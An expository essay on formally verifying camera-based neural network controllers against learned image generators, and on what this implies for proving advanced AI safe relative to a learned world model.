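# Verifying perception networks against learned image generators, as a precedent for proving AI safe relative to a world model

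## What it means to prove safety against a learned model

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. A proof covers every case, whereas testing covers only the cases tried. Engineers have long used such proofs on computer chips and software. More recently, researchers have applied them to neural networks that steer a vehicle from camera images, and some now want to apply them to advanced AI systems in general. In both lines of work, the proof has to rely on a mathematical model of the world, often one produced by machine learning. The proof does not establish that this model matches the world.

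*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, which starts from a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. A verification program then returns yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a sample run in which the property fails. The environment is included because it affects what the system does. For a device driver, an example from Jeannette Wing's *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the environment is the operating system around it. Engineers write the environment down to make their assumptions about it explicit.

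Classical verification assumes that the designer can supply a model of everything the environment might do. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that for some systems, a faithful and sufficiently precise model may be difficult or even impossible to provide. Device drivers are an easy case, because the boundary between driver and operating system is well defined. Seshia and colleagues give a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic as a hard case, because it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter.

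### The verification question

For a neural network *f*, the question has a compact form. Pick a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of forbidden outputs, and ask whether the following always holds:

*if x is in X, then f(x) is not in Y.*

How hard *X* is to write down depends on what the network takes in. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a controller that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. If the network took in only the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, *X* could be a rectangle, for example every distance up to ten metres on either side combined with every heading error up to ten degrees. But the network takes in a camera picture, shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. Setting a range for each pixel does not help, because almost every picture within those ranges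 is random noise, and nobody has a formula that picks out the ones that look like a runway.

Earlier researchers mostly worked around this by starting from a given picture and asking how far small changes to its pixels could change the network's output. This approach misses changes in lighting, or skid marks on the tarmac, which alter a picture in ways that small pixel changes do not.

A learned generator, which is a neural network trained to produce realistic images from a few input numbers, fills the gap. Katz and colleagues built one that takes the aircraft's two state variables and two latent variables, which represent variation not recorded in the state. Here that is chiefly the aircraft's position along the runway, which affects how much of a centreline dash is in view. The researchers fed the generator's output straight into the controller and treated the pair as a single network with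 four inputs, each with a known range. *X* is again a simple box, now of generator inputs, so existing tools can handle it. The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but these may not include every image the camera can take. Katz and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only "with respect to" the generator's images.

One safe steering command proves little, since each command moves the aircraft and so changes the next picture. Closed-loop verification uses equations for the aircraft's motion to work out every state it could reach over the whole trajectory. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a system as safe if the set of reachable outputs does not overlap the set of unsafe outputs at any time step. Exact reachable sets can be computed only in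 special cases, so verifiers normally use an over-approximation, an enlarged set guaranteed to contain everything reachable in the model.

### From images to outcomes

Proposals for provably safe advanced AI address the same kind of question about a system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and described its three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs change the world. A safety specification is a formal statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or at least bounds how far it does.

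Suppose a household robot carries hot soup to someone in bed. The specification might be that no soup lands on a person. The world model would describe the rooms, the floor, the robot's grip, and how people and soup move, so that one can predict what happens when the robot sends a given command to its motors. The verifier would check the robot's control program against every situation the world model allows, and either prove that no soup lands on a person or find a case where it does.

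Without the world model, one could prove that the robot never sends more than a certain current to its arm, but nothing about the soup. The person in bed cares about what the robot's outputs do. Dalrymple and colleagues include a world model because many of the properties people want concern the relation between inputs and outcomes, and without one a verifier can reach only the relation between inputs and outputs.

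The world model therefore plays the same role as the image generator in the aircraft proof. Both are environment models, meaning whatever a proof uses in place of reality. A world model has to cover more than the generator, which only has to produce what a camera sees, while a few lines of trigonometry calculate the aircraft's motion. A world model has to predict what happens next, which for a household robot includes what people do. This comparison is an inference from the shared form of the proofs. Katz and colleagues wrote about one aircraft on one runway and made no claim about AI in general.

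### The relative guarantee

We can treat the environment model *M* as the set of situations it allows. A finished proof establishes that the system is safe in every situation in *M*. Concluding that the system is safe in reality also requires the premise that every real situation lies in *M*, which the proof does not establish. The guarantee is therefore relative to *M* and does not cover situations outside it.

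Dalrymple and colleagues' definition reflects this. It requires a guarantee "with respect to the world model" and, separately, that the world model include all future effects relevant to the specification. This second criterion is the missing premise. Including it in the definition makes it something builders must satisfy, but leaves open whether they can.

The premise can fail a little without making the proof worthless. If the proof is sound and covers all of *M*, a failure can happen only in a situation outside *M*, and so

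*chance of failure ≤ chance of meeting a situation outside M.*

Suppose that one taxi run in a thousand includes a view that the generator cannot produce. Then the aircraft leaves the runway in at most one run in a thousand. It may never do so, since the controller might handle such views safely, but nobody has proved that it will. A run counts as outside *M* if even one picture in it does, or if the aircraft ever moves in a way that the equations rule out. Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of the bound that counts steps instead of runs. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a system proved safe against it should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, a lower bound that falls as the task gets longer.

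The remaining difficulty is bounding the right-hand side of the inequality, the chance of meeting something outside *M*. That chance depends on the world and cannot be worked out from *M* alone. Read literally, the bound can even be vacuous. The generator has four inputs, so its images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and a real photograph will almost never fall exactly on that surface. Katz and colleagues did not expect their generator to reproduce even its own training images exactly, so they measured how far each one lay from the nearest generated image. In practice, the argument relies on the looser premise that real images lie close to generated ones and that the controller responds to nearby images in much the same way. The part about the controller needs its own proof.

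### Omission, surplus and wrong probabilities

An omission is a real situation that the environment model cannot produce. A surplus is a situation that the model produces but that does not occur in reality. Coverage is the extent to which a model is free of omissions.

The dangerous errors in a world model are omissions. If the household robot's world model contains no cats, the verifier can prove the soup safe in every home without a cat, and the proof will still hold when the robot trips over one. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues tried and rejected appeared to produce only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes, so a controller that misread the dashes could have been proved safe against it. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of AI-written programs for robots, laboratories and factories, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that even with a correct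 specification and a finished proof, a robot can do harm if its sensor readings are wrong or its actions have effects that the model did not predict. They also report a case from robotic endoscopy in which a replay of recorded data, rather than a proof, appeared to support a particular controller design. On the physical equipment, the design completed none of 16 insertion attempts, and every attempt ended in an emergency stop.

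Learned models are prone to omissions partly because of what their training rewards. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) points out that standard methods for fitting a model to data minimise its average error. A model with a small average error can still have very large errors in some cases. The training of image generators has a similar weakness. Katz and colleagues trained their generator against a second network, which was trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, and a generator can do well in this kind of training by producing only a narrow range of convincing pictures.

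Surplus behaviour, which the world model allows but reality does not, wastes effort and reduces usefulness but seldom compromises safety. If the world model lets people cross a room at fifty metres a second, no way of carrying soup will count as safe, and the verifier will report collisions that could never occur. In a setting as complicated as city traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect a deliberately permissive environment model to yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. There was a small surplus in the aircraft study, where the generator drew strange artefacts when its latent variables were near the ends of their range. The researchers cut the ends off. Because this can also remove real pictures, they checked that the generator still matched the training data about as well as before.

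The two errors trade off against each other, because the obvious way to fix omissions is to make *M* bigger. Lützow and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. They add allowances for disturbance and error to a given model, and look for the smallest allowances that let the model reproduce all the measured data. In one of their experiments, the simulated "real" pendulum is 5 per cent longer than the pendulum in the model. With 500 recorded swings, their theorem gives a probability of at least 95 per cent that the widened model also covers a new swing, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶. Reaching 98 per cent at the same confidence takes about 1,160 swings.

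Those numbers are good, but they hold only if the new swings come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. They also depend on the method having only five allowances to set; setting more would require more data. The theorem does not guarantee complete coverage, which Lützow and colleagues say finite data cannot certify. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, states that safety properties carry over from model to system if and only if the model's reachable set contains the system's, and that in practice one can check this only for the samples one has.

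A probabilistic world model can also assign the wrong probabilities. Suppose the robot's world model does include wet floors, but gives them a chance of one in 10,000 per trip, and gives the robot a one-in-ten chance of slipping on a wet floor. The verifier multiplies these and bounds the risk from slipping at one in 100,000. If floors are in fact wet on one trip in a hundred, the true risk is one in a thousand, a hundred times higher, although nothing is missing from the model. This kind of error can undermine a proof that bounds a probability, but not one that covers every situation in *M* regardless of likelihood.

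Seshia and colleagues argue that a model should include the uncertainty in its learned parameters. The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues allows this by letting a world model return a set of probability distributions rather than just one. The verifier can then check safety under the worst distribution in the set. This helps, but the proof still depends on the model being accurate, because the true distribution has to lie in the set.

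It is unclear how far the aircraft case carries over to AI systems that act in the open world. The problem may recur, because a world model is also an environment model and a proof against it rests on the same unproved premise. It may be worse, because a model of an open-ended environment can leave out far more situations than a model of a runway can. Or it may be manageable, if builders can put a trustworthy limit on the model's errors or keep the system in places where the model is known to be good.

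## How image-based controllers are verified against learned generators

A year before the aircraft study, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used a learned generator to verify a classifier that looks for 40 attributes, such as baldness or a beard, in still photographs of celebrities. They wanted to prove that the classifier's answers stay the same while a head turns from one side to the other.

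Nobody has a formula for the views of a head between a photograph and its mirror image, so Mirman and colleagues generated them with an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses a picture into a short list of latent variables, and a decoder network, which turns such a list back into a picture and acts as the generator. The researchers encoded the photograph and its mirror image as two points in the latent space (the space of all possible lists) and drew a straight line between them. Decoding the points along that line produces pictures of the head at intermediate angles.

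Most verification tools enclose such a set of pictures in a convex shape, which also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of any two pictures in the set. The average of a face and its mirror image is an unrealistic double exposure, and a tool that must allow for it usually proves nothing. Mirman and colleagues' method follows the line itself. Their networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so each layer bends the line into a chain of straight pieces. The method tracks the pieces exactly while there are few of them. When there are too many, it replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with boxes that contain them, so whatever it proves still holds.

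It gives two kinds of guarantee. A deterministic guarantee covers every picture on the path. The researchers obtained one for 32 of the 40 attributes as the head turned, and for 30 on another path that gradually adds a moustache to a face. A probabilistic guarantee gives proven bounds on the fraction of the path where the answer stays the same. For the "no beard" attribute on the moustache path, that fraction lies between 0.83522 and 0.83528. Sampling pictures along the path could also estimate the fraction, but with some chance of error.

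Mirman and colleagues point out that one can use a trusted generator to check a classifier, or a trusted classifier to check a generator. Someone who trusts neither learns only that the two are consistent with each other. The same is true of a proof about a vehicle, with the controller in place of the classifier.

### Building a generator for the runway

Katz and colleagues took their pictures from X-Plane 11, a flight simulator, in which a Cessna with a camera on its right wing taxis at 5 metres a second along a 200-metre stretch of runway. They placed the aircraft in 10,000 random states, at a distance *p* of up to 11 metres on either side of the centreline and with a heading error *θ* of up to 30 degrees. For each state, they saved the small greyscale picture that the controller would receive.

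The generator they trained on these pictures is a conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN). It is "adversarial" because it was trained against a network that spots fakes, and "conditional" because its inputs include the aircraft's state. The first version had a convolutional design, which suits images, but most verification tools could not handle it. The researchers therefore trained a smaller network to reproduce its pictures, a technique called distillation. This copy has four hidden layers of 256 ReLU units, which is small enough for the verifier, and it still draws a recognisable runway.

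The generator in the proof is thus a copy of a network that imitates a simulation of a runway. With the generator joined to the controller, the verifier has to cover only four inputs: *p*, *θ* and two latent variables that each range from −0.8 to 0.8.

### From one steering command to a whole taxi run

The controller has a learned part and a hand-written part. A neural network estimates *p* and *θ* from the picture, and a formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle *φ*:

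*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

The minus signs steer the aircraft back towards the centreline. Two equations, also written by hand, then give its next state:

*p* ← *p* + *v* Δ*t* sin *θ*

*θ* ← *θ* + (*v*/*L*) Δ*t* tan *φ*

Here *v* is the speed, *L* is the distance between the front and back wheels, also 5 metres, and Δ*t* is a short time step.

There are infinitely many states, so the verifier groups them into cells. It divides the ranges of *p* and *θ* into 128 parts each, giving 16,384 rectangular cells of about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, it finds the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could command from any state in the cell, with any allowed values of the latent variables. It computes rough limits, then splits the inputs into smaller boxes and recomputes until the limits are within 0.0001 of the true ones.

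The motion equations turn those limits into a rectangle of possible next states. The calculation pairs the largest *p* with the largest *θ*, and the largest *θ* with the largest steering angle, so that the rectangle doesn't miss any possible next state. Every cell that the rectangle touches counts as a possible successor. The result is a map of the whole state space, with arrows from each cell to its possible successors.

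Proving that the aircraft stays on the runway is now a matter of following arrows. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline, so every cell beyond them gets the mark *F* = 1. For any other cell *c*,

*F*(*c*) = the largest *F*(*c′*) among the successors *c′* of *c*.

A cell therefore gets a 1 if any chain of arrows leads from it off the runway, and a 0 otherwise. An aircraft that starts in a cell with a 0 stays on the runway as long as its pictures come from the generator and it moves as the equations predict. Katz and colleagues proved this for starting positions across the full width of the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small.

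For their second result, they followed the arrows forwards from every cell within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading. The set of reachable cells shrank at first and stopped changing after 16 seconds. The remaining cells lie near the centreline and have small heading errors, so the aircraft reaches them within 16 seconds and then stays there. This does not by itself show that the aircraft stays on the runway before then. By the motion equations, an aircraft that starts at the edge and points 10 degrees outwards must cross the edge before it can turn back.

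Katz and colleagues coloured the cells marked 0 grey and those marked 1 red. Red means the analysis is inconclusive. The steering limits apply to a whole cell, the motion calculation pairs extremes that may never occur together, and the successor rule rounds up to whole cells. Each step can add arrows that no aircraft could follow, and a chain leading off the runway may depend on one of them. Showing that a red cell is unsafe would require finding an actual run that leaves the runway.

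Some red cells are surely unsafe. An aircraft half a metre from the edge, pointing 20 degrees outwards, drifts sideways at 1.7 metres a second and reaches the edge in about 0.3 seconds, which leaves almost no time to turn. Cells where the calculation was merely too coarse are also red, so the colour does not distinguish the two cases.

### Narrowing down the inconclusive cells

Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, traced the coarseness to two sources. One arises within a single step, because the older method keeps only the range of positions and the range of steering angles in each cell, without recording which angle goes with which position. The aircraft furthest to the right in a cell tends to steer hardest to the left, but the method also considers that aircraft making the weakest correction. Cai and colleagues reduced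 this error by composition, analysing the generator, the controller and the motion equations together so that each position keeps its own steering angle.

The other source is the rounding to whole cells after every step, which slightly enlarges the reachable set each time. To reduce this, they use unrolling, which chains several copies of the generator, controller and motion equations into one large network so that the verifier rounds only once per chain.

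For one starting cell of the taxiing aircraft, the older method counted 55 cells as reachable after two steps. Composition reduced that to 40, and adding two-step unrolling reduced it to 25. From the full set of starting cells, the final region near the centreline contained 661 cells with the older method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and two-step unrolling. In Cai and colleagues' own run of the older method, the region settled after 22 seconds, whereas Katz and colleagues had reported 16.

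They then studied a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary vehicle ahead. The state is the distance to the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres a second. A grid of 100 by 100 cells covers these ranges. The controller takes a camera image as input and adjusts the brakes 20 times a second.

Without unrolling, composition could not prove any cell safe, even for a car 60 metres from the obstacle and almost at rest. Such a car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but a cell is 60 centimetres long. Because some states in the cell cross into the next one, the verifier treats the whole of the next cell as reachable. Repeating this rounding for about a hundred steps is enough to make the obstacle count as reachable.

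Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669 safe. Simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. Unrolling more than three steps was impractical because each step adds another copy of the networks and another set of latent variables.

Slowing the controller reduced the share of cells left undecided, to 7.4 per cent at 10 adjustments a second and 3.5 per cent at 5. The slower controllers were easier to verify only because the car moves further between the verifier's roundings. They drove slightly less safely, with 1.7 and 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells.

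Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, used the same generator and grid and determined for every cell whether a collision was possible. They first sample thousands of runs from each cell to look for a collision. If they find none, they calculate forwards as before, splitting cells where the limits are too loose. For cells that remain undecided, they also work backwards from a collision to find all the states that could still lead to one in the time left, and check that the forward calculation never reaches them. This backward step settled 3,774 cells.

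| Pictures and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey pictures, 2025 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey pictures, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour pictures, 2026 method, new generator | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The first two rows show that an inconclusive verdict can be weak evidence of danger. Of the 3,868 cells the 2025 method left undecided, 3,867 turned out to be safe and one contained a collision. In the third row, nearly all the undecided cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing the colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They do not claim that their results are immune to computer rounding errors, so even the completed grid falls slightly short of a strict proof.

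With enough computing time, a verifier can settle almost every question about a fixed generator of this size. But the answers apply only to that generator's pictures, which were not very good. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with fresh frames from a driving simulator, using a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The grey generator scored 0.449. Nobody has published that generator's training pictures, so part of the shortfall may come from differences between the scenes.

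### Redesigning the generator

Several researchers have since changed the generator. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They and Akinwande and colleagues both call their generators world models, but these generators only produce what the camera would see, and the motion equations remain separate.

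Geng and colleagues avoided a conditional GAN because its latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody knows how wide their ranges should be. If the ranges are too wide, the verifier has to consider many pictures that the camera would never take. They tested their own generator on four simulated tasks, including a braking car and a pole balanced on a cart. The verifier's bounds on how safely each run would go were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conditional GAN.

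The generator was also trained to draw pictures that make the controller act as it would on the real ones. Errors in parts of a picture that the controller ignores don't affect the proof. Giving this goal a very large weight made the pictures much worse, but the controller's actions stayed accurate. A generator trained this way suits one controller, so a new controller would probably need a new generator.

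Without latent variables, the generator produces only one image per state, so it omits other images the camera could capture in that state. If the same stretch of road looks different at noon and at dusk, the generator can match at most one of the two views. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not handle large changes in lighting well, and that their certificates hold only for the loop that contains the generator.

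Akinwande and colleagues kept a latent variable but gave it a physical meaning. In their colour generator, it is the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. A proof over the whole range therefore covers every height of the sun, but clearly not rain or fog. The generator has fewer than 29,000 parameters and scored 0.823 on structural similarity, against 0.489 for a conditional GAN more than a hundred times its size. The verifier also includes sequences that cannot occur, since it allows the sun to jump from the horizon to directly overhead between frames. This makes the proof harder but no less reliable. Akinwande and colleagues state that the design gives no formal guarantee that the generator matches the camera.

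Other researchers replace the conditional GAN with explicit geometry. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) models changes in the image as geometric transformations, such as rotations, and uses them to calculate bounds on the pixel values. This works when a few such transformations account for what the camera sees. Katz and colleagues had used a learned generator because complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric description.

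*Abstract Rendering* (2025) is an intermediate case, because the scene is learned but the rendering rules are explicit. The scene is a Gaussian splat, which represents a place as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, usually fitted to photographs. The method computes limits on every pixel's value across all the pictures a camera could take while moving through a continuous range of positions. The proof doesn't cover anything that was absent when the photographs were taken.

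### Adding a margin for error

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, add the missing premise to their theorem by assuming that, for every state and environmental condition, some setting of the latent variables produces an image within a distance *ε* of what the camera would see. The theorem covers every image within *ε* of a generated one, so a camera image no longer has to match a generated image exactly.

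If the assumption holds, the computed set of states contains every state the real vehicle could reach. The real vehicle and the model start in the same state. The real picture lies within *ε* of some generated picture, so the controller's response to it is among the responses considered, and the vehicle's next state is in the computed set. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

Nobody has proved the assumption. To test it, Ma and colleagues took each picture in a test set and searched for the latent variables that brought the generator's output closest to it. The average error fell quickly as they gave the generator more latent variables. But the assumption is about the worst picture in any state and any surroundings, so an average over a test set cannot establish it.

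The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it treats the surroundings and the starting state differently. It covers every setting of the latent variables, but only a random sample of starts. If the verifier proves safety for *V* out of *N* sampled starts, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

*chance that a new start is safe ≥ V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).*

The researchers used 2,000 starts and *δ* = 0.05, which makes the last term about 0.03. If the verifier succeeded on 1,900 of the starts, for example, at least 92 per cent of all starts would be safe, with 95 per cent confidence. The formula holds for any distribution of starts, but new starts must come from the same distribution as the sample.

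Ma and colleagues trained controllers to be easier to verify, then applied the method to four systems that used them: a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car that follows a lane, a physical one-tenth-scale car in a miniature city, and a simulated drone. They adapted the physical car's generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs. The drone's task was to avoid an obstacle, but its listed safety properties are limits on its altitude and tilt, which would not rule out a collision.

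Ma and colleagues also tried a diffusion generator, which makes an image by removing noise from random pixels. For the taxiing aircraft, controllers trained with the conditional GAN performed better and had stronger safety guarantees than those trained with the diffusion generator. All the generators produced greyscale images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, and they list high-resolution images as an unsolved problem.

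### What was known and what was learned

The taxiing and braking proofs draw on the same few ingredients, and people supplied most of them by hand.

| Ingredient | Taxiing aircraft | Braking car | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance from centreline, heading error | Distance to obstacle, speed | Chosen by hand |
| Motion | Two equations | Two equations | Written by hand |
| Safety property | Stay within 10 metres of the centreline | Stop before the distance reaches zero | Written by hand |
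| Controller | Network that reads the picture, plus a steering formula | Networks that read the picture and set the brakes | Mostly learned, but itself the object of the proof |
| Picture for each state | Generator with two latent variables | Generator with four latent variables | Learned, in place of the camera |

The controller is also learned, but this causes no comparable difficulty because the verifier works on the same network that would steer the vehicle, with all its weights known. The generator, by contrast, is a learned model of something else, which in both cases was a simulator. Even a generator that reproduced the simulator perfectly would still differ from a real runway or road.

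The motion equations are also a model and could be wrong. They assume a constant taxi speed and leave out wind and skidding tyres. But an engineer can read the two short equations, see what they leave out and test them against measurements. Nobody can check the roughly 232,000 parameters of the aircraft's generator one by one.

The hand-written parts also limit the errors a bad generator can cause. The generated images affect the aircraft only through the steering angle, and the car only through the brakes. Nonsensical images could make the verifier compute the wrong steering angle, but they could not move the edge of the runway or make the simulated aircraft jump sideways.

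## The case that world models can be made good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone will not make advanced AI safe, and they draw on the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent a decade. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A million miles without trouble show only that a self-driving car rarely fails in the traffic it met. That record may no longer apply if other drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it. Powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will change.

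An engineer with a model of a bridge can calculate how a storm that has never happened would affect it. A good enough world model would allow the same kind of calculation for an AI system.

### What the definition requires

The definition of guaranteed safe AI has three criteria. The safety specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the computation continues. The world model should include all relevant future effects and, if feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

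That last criterion is less demanding than it sounds, because it covers only what is relevant. A model for a robot carrying soup can leave out the soup's price. Over-approximation also replaces omissions with extra possibilities. If nobody knows how slippery a kitchen floor is, the model can allow every degree of grip from ice to rubber, but the robot must then move as if it might be on ice.

However, the condition "if feasible" means that builders who cannot over-approximate fall back on a best estimate, which can have omissions. Judging what is relevant also takes a good deal of knowledge about the world. For example, someone who leaves cats out of the soup model has wrongly judged them irrelevant to soup.

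How hard the criterion is to meet depends on the application. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight. For translating a program from one language to another, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For medical diagnosis, it is a model of the human body and of the outside factors that contribute to disease. For a household robot, the safety requirement is that no harm come to people, but the world model they list includes only the layouts of homes, the household tasks and the constraints on the robot, not people. The sketch is only a few lines long, and a real project would surely add them, but the omission shows how easily something can be left out of a world model.

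### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if someone built it. Levels 2 and 3 involve causal models, which record what influences what and can therefore predict the effect of an intervention. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from their paper.

| Level | World model | Example for a soup-carrying robot |
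|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the system's design | A robot trained on thousands of deliveries |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts what the robot's sensors will register next |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models they already have | A network that proposes many explanations of spills, including those engineers know |
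| 3 | One or more causal models, perhaps machine-made, that experts have fully audited | A readable program for floors, grip and soup |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | A simple model of sloshing, proved to allow for everything the liquid can do |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the current to the arm never exceeds a limit |

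Level 5 provides the most safety because it needs no world model, but few specifications can reach it. No specification about soup can hold in every possible world, because in some of them the soup leaps out of any bowl, but a specification about the robot's own outputs can. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this level for sensors and accept that nobody could treat social phenomena with the same rigour.

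I infer from Dalrymple and colleagues' definitions that the runway generator belongs at level 1, though they do not classify it themselves. The generator is a trained network, and nobody can tell from its parameters which views of the runway it leaves out. The aircraft's two motion equations belong higher, perhaps at level 3, because an expert can read and check them. Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to mix levels. They place hand-built models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous, because writing a model by hand does not prove that it is a sound abstraction of physics.

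Dalrymple and colleagues sort approaches into those that qualify as guaranteed safe AI, those that may qualify or come close, and those that fail to provide a high-assurance guarantee. By their definition, the taxiing proof, which relies on a level 1 world model, does well on the verifier but falls short on the world model, because nobody has shown that the generator can produce every relevant view. A better simulator might produce them all, but nobody could confirm that by inspecting it. They write that people must be able to trust the model's correctness, so it should ideally be interpretable. The case that world models can be made good enough therefore depends mostly on getting above level 1.

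### Programs that people can read

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers could do the same for the world economy, a sensitive ecosystem or the users of an AI system. A language model could instead write the world model as a probabilistic program, an ordinary program that also makes random choices. Each run produces one possible course of events, and many runs show how likely each outcome is.

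People can read such a program. If one line sets the chance of a wet floor at one trip in 10,000, a cleaner can object that floors are wet far more often. The language model writes most of the program, so the method could scale to large models. Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to produce a world model at level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result.

An audit is better at catching wrong lines than missing ones. The cleaner can dispute the figure for wet floors because it is on the page, but someone has to think of the cat unprompted. The level 2 test has the same weakness. Checking that a generator gives enough weight to published scientific models can reveal that it leaves out something scientists know, but not something nobody has thought of. These limits are inferences from how the checks work. Careful auditors could reduce them by searching accident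 records for causes missing from the program.

Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for this route. Yu (2026) argues in *Towards Safe World Models*, a review that draws on 163 works, that accuracy would not be enough. Errors can also enter through a system's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans, and they can persist when the system updates its model.

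*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic abstraction of it that is simple enough for a verifier to analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models with a measurable abstraction error. A verifier can account for this error by widening the model by the measured amount, provided the measurement also holds in situations where the error wasn't measured.

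### Weighing rival theories

Machine learning models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations. Suppose the soup robot has made 500 deliveries, all on carpet, and two theories explain them equally well: the robot slips on any hard floor, or it slips only on wet ones. A network trained on the deliveries may predict one outcome for a dry marble floor without indicating that the deliveries fit both theories.

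Bayesian inference keeps both theories. It gives each theory *T* a weight in the light of the data *D*:

*P*(*T* | *D*) ∝ *P*(*D* | *T*) × *P*(*T*)

The last term is the prior, the theory's weight before any data arrived. If the two theories start with equal weights, the weights are still equal after 500 deliveries on carpet, and the verifier has to take the chance of slipping on marble seriously. The robot then crosses a dry marble floor without slipping. If the first theory gave that result a probability of 0.1 and the second gave it 0.9, their weights become 10 and 90 per cent.

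The exact calculation would have to cover every possible theory, which usually takes far too much computing. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two approximations. One trains a neural network to propose theories roughly in proportion to their weights. The other, called sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a large sample of theories and adjusts it as data comes in. Both improve with more computing, and training can continue while the system is in use. The researchers would also favour theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them. They expect this approach to reach level 2, or level 4 with additional checks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the paper's core authors, has discussed this approach in more detail elsewhere.

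More computing brings the approximation closer to the correct weights, but not necessarily closer to the truth, because a theory with a prior of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the data. If no theory under consideration contains a cat, more computing won't add one. Bayesian inference handles doubt only between the theories it considers, so the risk is now of omitting a theory rather than a situation. That is some progress, because one theory can cover a great many situations.

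### Building up from physics

The most ambitious approach starts from the laws of physics and simplifies them without losing anything that matters. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, observe that a computation can approximate any physical system. The difficulty is bounding the approximation's error and deriving from that a bound on the system's behaviour. They suggest formalising the approximations physicists already use. For example, physicists moving from atoms to molecules to fluids drop detail they no longer need at each step.

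Dalrymple and colleagues define what a successful simplification would be. Let *x* be the detailed state of the world and let *f* advance it by one step. Let *a* translate a detailed state into the simplified descriptions that fit it, and let *g* advance those descriptions by one step. Leaving probabilities aside, the abstraction is sound if, for every *x*,

*a*(*f*(*x*)) ⊆ *g*(*a*(*x*)).

In the soup example, *x* gives the position and speed of every molecule in the bowl, and the simplified description gives only the height of the surface. Suppose the simplified model allows the surface to rise by up to two centimetres per step as long as the robot accelerates gently. The model is sound if real soup never rises by more than that under the same conditions. A proof establishes that the model then omits no behaviour that the physics allows, whereas Katz and colleagues could only compare generated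 pictures with samples.

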